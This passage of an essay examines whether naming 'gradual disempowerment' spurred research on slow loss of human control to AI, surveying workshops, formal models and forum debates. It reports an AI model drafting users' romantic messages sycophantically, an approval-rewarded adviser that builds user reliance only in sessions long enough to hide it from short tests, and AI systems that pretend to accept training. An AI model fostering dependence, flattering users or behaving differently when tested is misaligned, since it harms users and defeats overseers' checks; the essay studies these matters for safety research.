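The same week, David Duvenaud, another of the authors, and his colleagues held a workshop called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the talks, including an exchange directly relevant to the third claim. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, presented joint work with Allan Dafoe on historical cases where technological competition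 pushed states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. Under some conditions, such as competition between only two states, the model has stable outcomes in which citizens keep their welfare.

Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which AGI arrives and human interests are still respected. He worried that the workshop would give the impression that "experts are calmly handling the situation", and he wanted to start a new field of research. A second workshop followed in San Diego in December and a third in May 2026. The titles of the first two left out "gradual disempowerment" because the organisers preferred to describe the question rather than use the term as a brand. Measuring the field by searching for the term would therefore miss them.

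The guest lists also show that the workshops' speakers were already interested in the subject. Dafoe had co-written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2020. The announced speakers for December included Kasirzadeh and, tentatively, Korinek, both of whom had published their own versions of the worry before 2025. The workshops brought together people who had been working separately, which may be valuable but is different from recruiting new people.

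Four of the authors also trained newcomers by mentoring a project at MATS in the summer of 2025. The project's summary, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), refers to a "small but growing literature" on the subject. The workshops and the MATS project are weak evidence of uptake, which means that people other than those who coined a label use it. They do show that the authors kept working on the problem after they named it, which none of the earlier writers had done on the same scale.

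Some people outside this circle took up the term. About a year after the paper came out, one of its co-authors wrote in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that the term had "entered the lexicon". The co-author mentioned articles in *The Economist* and *The Guardian* and, with a warning about selection bias, repeated a friend's remark that the paper was the most discussed of the year at Google DeepMind. In the co-author's experience, people outside AI safety find gradual disempowerment more convincing than the idea of a rogue AI.

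The public seems to have noticed much less. Twenty-one months after the paper, the headline of the CBS News report still called this a doom scenario "you've never heard of". The reporter explained it from scratch using an invented company, Hammer Co., whose owner likes the staff but has to replace them with robots because a competitor has. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks progress in robotics and considers gradual disempowerment his top worry, told CBS News that the idea had not reached "the mainstream consciousness".

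### Money, people and official reports

If the name led to more work on the problem, budgets and staff numbers should have grown, but few figures are available. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number for many other risks "in the tens". If gradual disempowerment is one of those other risks, the field was still small after it was named. Without a matching figure for 2024, we can't tell whether it had grown.

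Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, helped pay for one of the formal models described below. The 80,000 Hours profile of the problem lists Coefficient Giving among the organisations where people might research it. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the grant and the profile are not fully independent signs of interest.

Douglas and Duvenaud, who helped coin the term, also helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as did Kasirzadeh. The report's definition of loss of control would still exclude the wholesalers' systems, which do what their owners ask, at least until the owners could no longer switch them off.

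### Research on individuals

The largest study of disempowerment so far came from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between Claude and members of the public, using software designed to protect users' privacy. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards, so the study mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user in one of these ways.

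Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. All kinds were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships and health. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

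Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025. They could not say why, but one possibility is that different kinds of people had started to send feedback. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its AI on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

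Douglas and Duvenaud, two of the study's four authors, had also written the 2025 paper. The study connects the two by explaining that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the people in those teams stop expressing their own values and the teams still win, important work will drift away from human values before AI has replaced anyone.

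The shared word still makes the connection look closer than it is. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. They also allow that someone can be empowered in a world that goes against their values. A former buyer who understood exactly what had happened to the country's food supply but could do nothing about it might not count as situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 scenario is more permanent and structural than what they measured.

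Anthropic might have done this study even without the 2025 paper. Sharma and Duvenaud had already worked together on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and several of the new findings could be classed as sycophancy. The paper probably influenced the study's definitions and title more than the decision to examine conversations.

A mathematical model published in August 2026 deals with the same kind of dependence. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether an AI that can only give advice is safe because people are free to ignore it. The model tracks the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, which changes after every round:

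next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose a person starts with no reliance, η is 0.1 for each message, and δ is 0.05. After ten rounds, the person follows the advice about 54% of the time, and the share levels off at two thirds. If the adviser then stops building reliance, the share halves in about 14 rounds.

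Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure no matter what the adviser says, and proves that this power never rises, and can fall, as ε (the share of behaviour that advice steers) grows. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, which is realistic for a chatbot. Even a small ε can matter. If advice steers 5% of someone's behaviour and they look about ten steps ahead, the model's upper bound on their loss is half the most they could have gained.

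An adviser that is rewarded for approval will build up reliance on itself only if the relationship lasts long enough to make the effort worthwhile. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Someone who tested the adviser in short sessions would find nothing wrong. Limiting its influence from outside or regularly erasing its memory would help, but would also make it less useful and would not undo harm already done.

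Oberman writes that Kulveit and colleagues "name and argue the phenomenon this paper formalizes". That is the clearest acknowledgement of a debt in any of these studies, but the mathematics has other sources. The question about advice comes from research on confining AI that dates back to at least 2012, and Oberman traces the idea of a system that changes its own users to a 2020 paper by Krueger and others. The model also leaves out competitors and the loss of skills through disuse, both of which trapped the wholesalers. Oberman says its guarantees apply to one relationship and can't be used to determine what happens to a whole society.

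### Research on groups

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a second person. They built simulated grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. An AI assistant moves boxes to help the user, and its training doesn't reward it for considering the bystander.

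The assistant tries to raise the user's "empowerment", a measure that other researchers introduced in 2005. It is the mutual information between a series of actions and the state of the world afterwards, or how much the actions reveal about the result. A bystander who is equally likely to head for any of four rooms, and always gets there, has 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant moves the boxes so that every route leads to the same room, the bystander can still walk about but has zero empowerment. Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's empowerment, added up over time, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

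By that test, between 27% and 96% of the computer-generated worlds showed disempowerment, depending on the conditions. Changing the assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues designed the worlds to bring out the effect, and their bystanders never learn to work around the assistant. The percentages therefore don't predict how often real assistants will disempower bystanders.

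This study only cites the 2025 paper. The study's introduction mentions gradual disempowerment as a possible result of such assistants, but the measure of empowerment is twenty years older than that paper, and "disempowerment" is the natural word for a fall in empowerment. A count of papers that contain the term would still include this study.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, came closer to the subject of the 2025 paper, people's collective influence. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the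 minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

For example, a committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. If AI systems replace two of the people, humans still hold a majority of the seats, but only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human, so any disagreement among the three people gives the AI systems a say in the result.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence over decisions. Organisations can remove people from a decision, or they can give AI a vote, as in the committee. The third way is agenda control, where AI has no vote but chooses which options people see. For example, a wholesaler's owner might approve every contract, but only from a list of three that software drew up. In the worst case, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could also be a small group of human rulers, so it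 matters who the members are as well as how many coalitions remain.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux traces the project to a personal worry about handing decisions to machines, and describes the problem without using the term "gradual disempowerment". RAND's summary of the report uses it once, in a recommendation to track coalitions over time. The summary also refers to "several theories" of an irreversible loss of control, which may well include the 2025 paper's. Even so, the project appears to have its own starting point and mathematics, and the term contributes little to either. Boudreaux's team is now developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

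The clearest candidate for relabelling is *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, March 2026). Political scientists have long discussed policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower problems. Sahoo argues that it is the main route by which people will lose power. Governments that rush from one crisis to the next deplete the expertise they need for anything else, which makes delegating more to AI look sensible. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard remedies such as giving people a way to contest decisions.

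The simulated dates depend on assumptions about how fast capacity decays, so they are not forecasts. Sahoo is only partly relabelling policy myopia, because the new framing led to different advice. Someone who sees myopia as a problem of attention would try to direct attention better, whereas Sahoo wants to protect budgets for long-term work and require slow human deliberation even when it is inefficient.

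None of these five studies tests the third claim, that institutions serve people less well once they need people less. The historical work that MacInnes presented at the first workshop comes closer to testing it, and that work would have made sense whatever the risk was called.

### Whether the term describes one problem

The co-author who wrote that the term had entered the lexicon also admitted that there was still "a lot of confusion" about what it meant. The 2025 paper had introduced a concept and argued that it would lead to catastrophe, and people tended to confuse the concept with the argument. The post gives ten ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment, including the replacement of workers, the indifference of companies and governments, late capitalism, evolution and the loss of human skills. The co-author doubts that the loss of skills leads to total disempowerment, but CBS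 News puts it near the centre of its account.

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, has objected that the term merges scenarios whose solutions are unrelated. For example, it covers both some people losing power and everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the 2025 paper, accepts that states will care less about citizens whose labour has no economic value, and that power could therefore pass to a few owners, executives and officials. But it finds little argument in the paper that these people would lose power too, unless their AI was misaligned.

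Remedies for the two scenarios can conflict. One reader of the co-author's post wants to spread the power from AI as widely as possible, and so no longer sees the theft of AI models as bad. That position has some logic if the problem is concentration of power. But more firms with powerful AI would also mean more competition, and competition forced the wholesalers to delegate. A funder with a programme on "gradual disempowerment" might therefore support projects that work against each other.

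In the thread where Larsen objected, someone replied that the term names something Christiano's account lacked. The third claim is a good candidate for what was missing. In Christiano's account, institutions fail people because they pursue the wrong measurements, which they could do while still needing human workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of leverage that would weaken people even if every measurement were accurate. This answers the charge that the term is redundant, but not Larsen's objection, because a term can name something new and still be too broad.

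Another reader of the co-author's post was more concerned with what the wording encourages people to do. In the reader's example, a button pays $1 million but slightly warms the planet with each press. If AI systems kept pressing it, people would call that a safety problem and try to take power away from the systems. When people press it, talk of disempowerment suggests that the aim is to keep them in charge. The reader would rather ask why people behave unsafely and how to change that, but appreciated that the newer framing gets through to many people better.

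Even the word "gradual" can mislead. Mowshowitz pointed out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the usual takeover scenarios, and CBS News warned readers that the word doesn't mean the danger is far off. One suggested replacement, "inexorable disempowerment", avoids this false reassurance but makes the outcome sound certain.

By June 2026 the term had reached military policy, but its meaning was still unsettled. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) list gradual disempowerment as one of three dangers that arms control should address, along with unintended escalation and AI systems that only pretend to accept their training. They expect commanders to replace people with faster and cheaper systems because their rivals will. Their example of what could be lost is Stanislav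 Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not follow procedure. But they also call for exploratory research to develop "a formal framework that clearly defines it". RAND had published a formal model two months earlier, but its coalitions measure something different from Anthropic's distorted beliefs or Yang's blocked bystanders, and no one had settled which of these, if any, was gradual disempowerment.

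## How the lack of a name could cause neglect

"Gradual disempowerment" arrived together with an argument, a research agenda and six authors who went on promoting it, so its history cannot show what the name achieved alone. Another way to assess the naming hypothesis is to ask how a missing name could hold work back, and whether each step is likely. The argument has three premises:

1. People find it harder to remember an unnamed problem, to find what others have written about it and to pass it on.
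2. Because of this difficulty, they do less work on the problem.
3. Nothing else makes up for the lost work.

If all three premises are true, a problem without a name gets less work than it would with one. This is neglect only if the extra work would have been worth doing. The premises are independent of one another. For example, people could still work hard on a problem that is very difficult to describe, if the few who understand it are sure that it matters.

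### Problems that leaders cannot see

Wei Dai made a related argument in November 2025, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can recognise them. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system with an unsolved problem they understand, but they may well release one with a problem they do not recognise. Researchers who solve a problem that leaders already understand remove a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to work on the hidden problems. Dai concludes that such work may even do harm, and that making a hidden problem understandable is almost as good as solving it.

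This argument relies on researchers and funders also missing the hidden problems, and so neglecting them. Dai offers no data for this, but it is plausible, because some problems are obscure or fall into blind spots that most people share. Still, a problem being hidden from leaders is only weak evidence that researchers miss it too, since researchers have training that leaders lack. One reader replied that a problem's legibility depends on the group, and gave gradual disempowerment as an example. Some people find the danger obvious, while others think it disappears once AI is aligned or under control. The problem had been named ten months before this reply, so the name had not settled the disagreement.

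Other readers doubted that leaders wait even when they understand a problem. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders can ignore such a visible problem, making a problem easier to recognise will not always lead anyone to work on it.

Dai's own idea had lacked a name. Dai hoped to give it "a convenient handle", and thought it terrible that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument in two or three decades. Several readers answered that people in AI safety already chose their work this way, even without a name for it. One pointed to a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had explained the core of the idea without the words "legible" and "illegible". In reply to a similar comment, Dai wrote that people who reason this way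 only implicitly cannot explain to others why they should change direction. On that view, a name is more useful for persuading others of an idea than for using it oneself.

### Memory

A name might help because people remember it. Scott Alexander's advice about "concept handles" in *Nonfiction Writing Advice* relies on this. He admires the handles of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on rationality and AI, such as "Pascal's mugging" and "belief in belief". Alexander writes that because all his readers know these phrases, they can discuss the ideas easily. He adds that a handle helps readers remember an idea and apply it to other problems.

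One commenter below the essay had an idea "hovering on the edge of consciousness" until another reader put it into words. That reader needed no new term, only an ordinary sentence explaining that people who use a group's vocabulary correctly show that they understand its ideas.

One of Dai's readers objected to the post's neutral title, arguing that people tend to remember the point a title makes and forget posts called something like "Musings on X". Dai admitted to a habit of writing such titles, partly out of fear that people who saw the conclusion would decide at once whether they agreed and not read on. When Dai asked for references and how strong the effect was, the reader admitted to "mostly going off intuitions" and suggested looking at the titles on the forum's list of its best posts.

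We can't answer the question from that list, because it leaves out any posts that had equally good titles and were forgotten. "Ascended economy" was in a title and still did not spread. The objector also thought that people would remember the phrase "illegible problems" from Dai's title, but not the conclusion about what to work on.

In *Language is not Just for Talking*, the psychologists Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) tested the simpler idea that names help people learn categories even when the names add no information. Participants imagined they were exploring a planet with two kinds of alien, one of which had a slightly flatter base and a ridge on its head. For each alien, they chose whether to approach or move away, then heard a bell if they were right or a buzzer if they were wrong. Some then also saw or heard a made-up name for that kind of alien, "leebish" or "grecious". Others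 saw the alien move up or down to show where it lived, or received no extra cue. Everyone had 144 turns, and the people who got names learned faster.

Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated this experiment online with 76 adults, one more than in the original. This time, names did not make people learn faster. Those who heard the names chose correctly about 9 percentage points more often than those who read them, but neither group clearly differed from the people who got no extra cue. The analysis treats each person's nine blocks of turns as if they came from nine different people. This exaggerates the evidence for the 9-point gap and makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect.

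*Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) reports the failure to replicate but still describes labels as often helpful, and suggests that their benefit may depend on small details of the task. Sorting aliens for a few minutes is also very different from remembering an argument about the economy for a year.

Labels can also slow learning, and they may make people remember less detail. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a computational model in which a label speeds up learning if the expectations it creates fit the category, and slows it down if they don't. Lupyan's research summary, *Some Past and Present Projects*, reports that people who label a chair "chair" find it harder to remember whether they have seen that particular chair before.

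If names work through memory, people who read an account of the wholesalers that names the problem should remember the problem better a week later than people who read the same account without the name. They should also be better at recognising it in a new setting, such as a hospital.

### Finding other people's work

Someone who remembers a problem perfectly may still not find the other people who have written about it. Suppose ten researchers have the same worry but describe it in different words. They form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of finding each other, we should expect about 2 pairs to do so. If all ten use the same term and the chance rises to 60%, we should expect 27.

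The benefit depends heavily on how many of them adopt the term, as the table shows. Pairs who share a term find each other with probability 0.6, and other pairs with probability 0.05.

| What the ten researchers do | Expected links |
|---|---|
| Each uses different words | 2.25 |
| Six use one term and four use their own words | 10.5 |
| Five use one term and five use a rival term | 13.25 |
| All ten use one term | 27 |

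Both probabilities are invented. The example assumes that everyone uses the term to mean the same thing and that the name attracts no newcomers. It also counts links rather than work, and the 25 extra links make no difference to the work if all ten would have written the same papers without hearing of one another.

*The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (Furnas, Landauer and Gomez, 1987) reports that when people spontaneously named things in five areas related to computing, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. Researchers describing a slow change in society probably have even more words to choose from, although they can try several searches and follow references from one paper to the next.

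Furnas and colleagues recommended accepting as many different words as possible for each thing, which made searches several times more successful. Authors could do something similar by listing other people's phrases for a problem alongside their own. If that tripled the probability in the example to 0.15, we should expect about 7 links, which is a clear improvement without any new name but still far fewer than 27.

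Researchers in different fields find it especially hard to share ideas. One of Dai's readers gave the example of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The modern version existed by 1970, but researchers first applied it to neural networks in 1982, a delay the reader attributed to the lack of web search. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) measured such barriers by comparing how often different fields use particular phrases in papers from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. A new name helps ideas cross these barriers only if researchers on both sides hear of it, and otherwise adds to the jargon outsiders have to learn.

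If names help people search, then once a problem has a shared name, researchers should start citing older papers on it that they used to miss. Citations to those papers should rise faster than citations to papers of the same age on neighbouring topics, and the difference should be larger for citations from other fields. A rise in citations to the paper that coined the term would not be enough to show this, because people cite that paper just to explain the word.

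### Knowing that others are interested

Researchers may also hold back from a problem until they know that enough other people care about it to form a field. Suppose each of the ten researchers would work on the shared worry for a year only after finding at least three others who had it. If any two of them have a 0.05 probability of finding each other, independently of other pairs, each researcher has less than a 1% chance of finding at least three. If the probability is 0.6, the chance is about 97%.

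In this version, a shared term produces twelve times as many links, but it has a larger effect on how many researchers start work, which rises from almost none to almost all of them. A name could therefore have a large effect on a field that is just short of the size it needs. If the researchers were willing to start alone, a name would have no effect in this way.

If this mechanism is right, the first people to join after a problem is named will already have been worried about it, and they will join at about the same time. If most of them had never thought about the problem before, persuasion is a better explanation. The 2025 workshops fit the prediction in one respect, since several speakers had published on the subject years earlier. But this also shows that those speakers did not need others to join them before they started.

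### Funding, jobs and policy lists

Funders and employers often sort work into categories. An applicant whose problem fits none of them has to explain the problem before the project, and may have only a page for both. Policymakers have a similar difficulty, because a government can hardly add a risk to its official list without naming it.

If headings matter, applications and appointments should increase soon after a funder adds a heading for a risk, even if nobody has published a new argument about it at the time. Applicants who relabelled their existing work would produce the same recorded increase, so ruling this out would require checking whether they had changed what they worked on or only what they called it.

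One of Dai's readers wrote that legible problems get more funding than illegible ones, but gave no figures. The reader's explanation was that when nobody understands a problem, it is hard to tell who is making progress on it and who is wasting their time. A heading would get an applicant working on such a problem past the first round, but it would not help the funder choose between applicants.

Dai pointed out that someone had already published a list of alignment problems that philosophers could help with. A philosopher who thought the problems were important still saw little appetite for such work among AI researchers. Listing the problems had evidently not been enough to make those researchers want the work.

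### Credit

Researchers also need recognition for their work. Someone who improves on the best solution to a famous problem can describe the result in one sentence, and others working on the problem have a reason to cite it. Someone who works on an unnamed problem first has to convince reviewers that the problem exists. Recognition should matter most to researchers without permanent jobs, so if the need for credit contributes to neglect, junior researchers should respond more strongly to a new name than senior ones.

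The wish for credit can also prevent a shared name from emerging. People who coin a successful term can expect a citation whenever others use it, so every author has a reason to invent a new one. In the example of the ten researchers, having two rival terms instead of one removes about half the benefit. The many names for slow loss of control before 2025 may partly reflect this incentive, although Critch coined most of them himself.

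A vague label might help a researcher's career more than a precise one. *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* describes how researchers can stretch a vague claim to cover data outside its original scope, or read it more narrowly so that it fits the data better. The claim then appears to have steady support, and journals, funders and hiring committees may reward the people behind it, even if everyone acts in good faith.

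Credit also depends on who proposes an idea. In *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, Wei Cheng and Weinberg studied how important new ideas spread among biomedical researchers and found that researchers underuse ideas introduced by women. Female scientists have fewer connections, and even researchers close to them, especially men, adopt their ideas less. Better names would not remove that gap unless women had been giving their ideas worse names than men had.

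### How new terms spread

In *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied which scientific terms succeed. They used software to extract terms from the titles and abstracts of about 38 million articles and found 56,540 that first appeared in or after 1993, including "dark energy" and "smartphone". They then counted the articles that used each term in every later year. Terms appeared in about 21 articles a year on average, but a few appeared in far more, and one reached 4,703 in a single year.

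One of their measures is close to crispness. For each term, they recorded which other terms appeared alongside it and how similar that pattern was to the previous year's. A term that keeps appearing with the same other terms probably keeps roughly the same meaning. With other factors held constant, a term whose consistency was one standard deviation higher appeared in 53% more articles the following year, or about 31 articles rather than 20. The same increase in how well a term fitted an established research topic went with 25% more articles, compared with 15% more for links to prominent ideas. Author prominence made a difference of only about 5%.

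These figures suggest that a stable meaning helps a term spread, but wide use could instead make a term's meaning appear stable. A term that appears in 500 articles a year will have steadier neighbours than one that appears in three, because chance variation matters less in a larger sample. Cheng and colleagues control for factors including a term's age, its field and the standing of the journals that publish it, but not for how many articles already use it.

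Consistency also added little at first. The same increase in consistency went with one to three extra articles a year in a term's first seven years, and about 15 once the term was more than 20 years old. Some of the difference arises because young terms appear in fewer articles anyway. Still, these figures give little reason to expect that a crisp name will quickly turn a handful of researchers into a field.

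The measure could miss the kind of vagueness that affects "loss of control". Writers might use that phrase next to the same words every year, such as "catastrophic" and "oversight", while disagreeing about what it means. The phrase would then score well on consistency despite being vague. This may explain why vague terms do well in some studies and consistent ones do well in others.

A more serious limitation for the naming hypothesis is that Cheng and colleagues treat "new idea" and "new term" as the same thing, so their data leave out ideas without names. Their comparison of names that spread with names that did not is evidence about what makes a good name, but it cannot show how much less work a problem gets when it has no name.

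### What could make up for a missing name

The premise that nothing else makes up for the lost work is the hardest to defend, because people have several other ways to find one another. If one of the ten researchers tracked down all the others' papers and wrote a review that everybody read, all 45 pairs would know of each other, 18 more than with the shared term. Kulveit and colleagues did something similar when they cited most of the earlier accounts of slow loss of control, even though those accounts used various names for it. But a review is harder to write without a common term to search for, and someone has to believe in the problem enough to make the effort.

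People who already talk to each other have less need of a name for a problem. Readers of LessWrong could follow the subject through links from one post to another, but an economist or political scientist who did not read the forum would not see those links. If connections like these make up for a missing name, naming a problem should bring in more new work from outside the community that first described it than from inside.

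Some people also look for problems that others have overlooked. One of Dai's readers saw the post as an application of a familiar idea among effective altruists, who prefer work that would not get done without them. Such people might give an unnamed problem extra attention because others give it too little. But they have to hear of the problem first, so they are more likely to help with one that has been described but not named than with one that nobody has noticed.

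Search has also changed, because tools based on language models can find papers from a description of a problem. A person worried about the wholesalers no longer has to know that Critch wrote about a "production web". If names matter mainly because people search by keyword, a missing name should reduce work on a problem less in 2026 than it did in 2016. The effect should be about the same if names matter because funders and employers need headings.

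## Other explanations for the same pattern

The naming hypothesis fits the main facts about slow loss of human control. Writers described the problem for more than twenty years, few people worked on it, and more research appeared soon after a name for it spread. Several other explanations fit these facts too. Some imply that the name made no difference, and others that the problem had not been neglected.

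### Interest that came before the name

Growing interest in the risk may have led to the name, because people need something to call a problem when they discuss it more. If so, conversations and drafts about the risk should have become more common before January 2025, and several people should have reached the idea independently at about the same time.

There are signs of both. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), a post written soon after the paper, Kulveit recalls discussing these risks with people for a year and a half. A technical alignment researcher who had not read the paper replied that William Brandon had made similar arguments to them in October, the month Critch introduced "industrial dehumanization", and that they had been thinking about the ideas ever since. Another reader had been thinking the post's central argument "basically word for word for a while"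 and had meant to write it up. Jedlička lists 2025 accounts of gradual disempowerment by Krook, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, and by Kasirzadeh alongside the January paper that named it. Some of these writers may have taken the idea from that paper, but Kasirzadeh had set out an account the year before.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. People nearly always discuss a subject for a year or more before they publish a long paper on it, so Kulveit's conversations would have happened even if the name later had a large effect. People can also have an idea without working on it. The researcher who heard Brandon's arguments found them important but carried on with technical alignment.

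Critch's experience in 2021 fits reverse causation better. He told a commenter that he hoped "robust agent-agnostic process" would serve as a handle for noticing structure in groups of AI systems. Few researchers were interested at the time, and few of them used the term. Perhaps names spread only when enough people already want one, although the term might also have failed because it was clumsy.

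### Names that people remember

Even if names had no effect, named worries would probably have more people working on them. Suppose there are 100 worries about AI, and 20 of them attract work for reasons unrelated to names, such as an accident or a funder's personal interest. The people who work on these 20 need something to call them, so 18 get names. Eight of the other 80 also get names, perhaps from bloggers. People would then be working on 18 of the 26 named worries, compared with 2 of the 74 unnamed ones.

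| | Work exists | No work | Share with work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named worries | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Unnamed worries | 2 | 72 | 3% |

In this example, a named worry is about 26 times as likely as an unnamed one to have someone working on it, even though no name caused anyone to work on anything. All 20 attractive worries have people working on them, including the two without names, and none of the other 80 do. The gap would therefore disappear if we looked at the two groups separately, but real worries don't come sorted into such groups.

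Forgetting widens the gap. If people forget six of the eight names that led to no work, somebody who later surveys the names still in use will find work on 18 out of 20, or 90%. The 72 worries that had neither a name nor any work will probably be missing from the survey.

"Gradual disempowerment" is the main example of a successful name because it caught on. Writers had already tried at least ten other names for versions of the same worry. If each of the eleven had an independent one in ten chance of catching on, regardless of its wording, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about two in three. Any name that caught on this way would now seem well chosen, even though its wording had made no difference.

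Most ideas about AI may get little work whether or not they have names. One reader of Kulveit's post complained that many good ideas are "barely talked about after they're introduced", and admitted to strongly supporting many such ideas and then never mentioning them again, for lack of time. If this is what usually happens, the small amount of work on slow loss of control before 2025 needs no special explanation.

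### Researchers who expected alignment to be enough

Some researchers knew about slow loss of control and had a reason not to work on it. In the forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the process was plausible if developers solved "single-single alignment" (getting one AI system to do what one person or organisation intends) without much extra cost. He did worry that some people would use AI to seize power from others, but he thought that was a different problem with different remedies.

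Greenblatt said he had not read the paper in detail. He doubted a kind of argument he had seen before, and he cited replies by Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy to a similar claim. They were responding to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021, so the objection predated the name by nearly four years.

Kosoy was among the readers who blamed the harm in Critch's story on ordinary misalignment. She accepted that a world with many AI systems might need some extra research. For example, systems that each serve their own user could still exhaust a shared resource. But she expected aligned systems to do much of this research themselves. Their owners could ask them to design more cooperative successors, and a system would have its own reason to become more cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. On this view, the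 food wholesalers' systems would have warned their owners about the trap years in advance and helped them negotiate a way out.

Christiano took the same view. He regarded it as a standard case of misalignment when an automated chief executive keeps its board happy day to day but drifts away from what the board really wants. He also disagreed with Critch about what new researchers should work on. Critch expected companies to put great effort into alignment anyway, so he wanted new researchers to study how companies and countries could bargain their way out of a race. Christiano replied that hardly anyone was working on alignment yet either, that fields are difficult to expand quickly, and that customers might be satisfied with subtly misaligned products. He had considered Critch's problem carefully and preferred alignment, which he also thought too few people worked on.

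Better terminology would not have settled the disagreement between Critch and Carl Shulman, another participant. Shulman argued that aligned advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die along with everyone else. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two fifths of the world economy. He thought these governments were few enough to strike a bargain and powerful enough to force companies to slow down. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century, against at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

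The disagreement greatly affects how much work the problem deserves. Suppose slow loss of control has a 10% chance of happening if nobody tries to prevent it. If solving alignment would remove four fifths of that risk, only 2 percentage points remain for other research to reduce. If it would remove none, all 10 remain, so other research could reduce the risk by up to five times as much.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, replied to Greenblatt with an argument between his own optimistic and pessimistic sides. The optimistic side agreed with Greenblatt that people don't want disasters, so they will ask their AI what is coming and what they can do about it, and an aligned AI will tell them. The pessimistic side proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack. Preferences often conflict, and an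 AI can change what someone seems to want by drawing attention to one consequence rather than another. A person may also prefer not to disturb the status quo. An AI that respects that preference is still aligned in Greenblatt's sense, even if the person ends up ruined. For example, it could help a wholesaler get this year's contracts without bringing up the next decade, if the wholesaler would rather not think about it.

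Byrnes saw two difficulties with trying to build AI that makes people wiser. People who are not yet wise would decide whether to use it, and it is hard to say that people control a system designed to change their minds. He did not choose a side. Kulveit, who joined the thread, recalled discussing the matter with Christiano many years earlier. They had disagreed about what happens when an AI starts from a person's conflicting values and extends them. Kulveit thought this process could lead almost anywhere.

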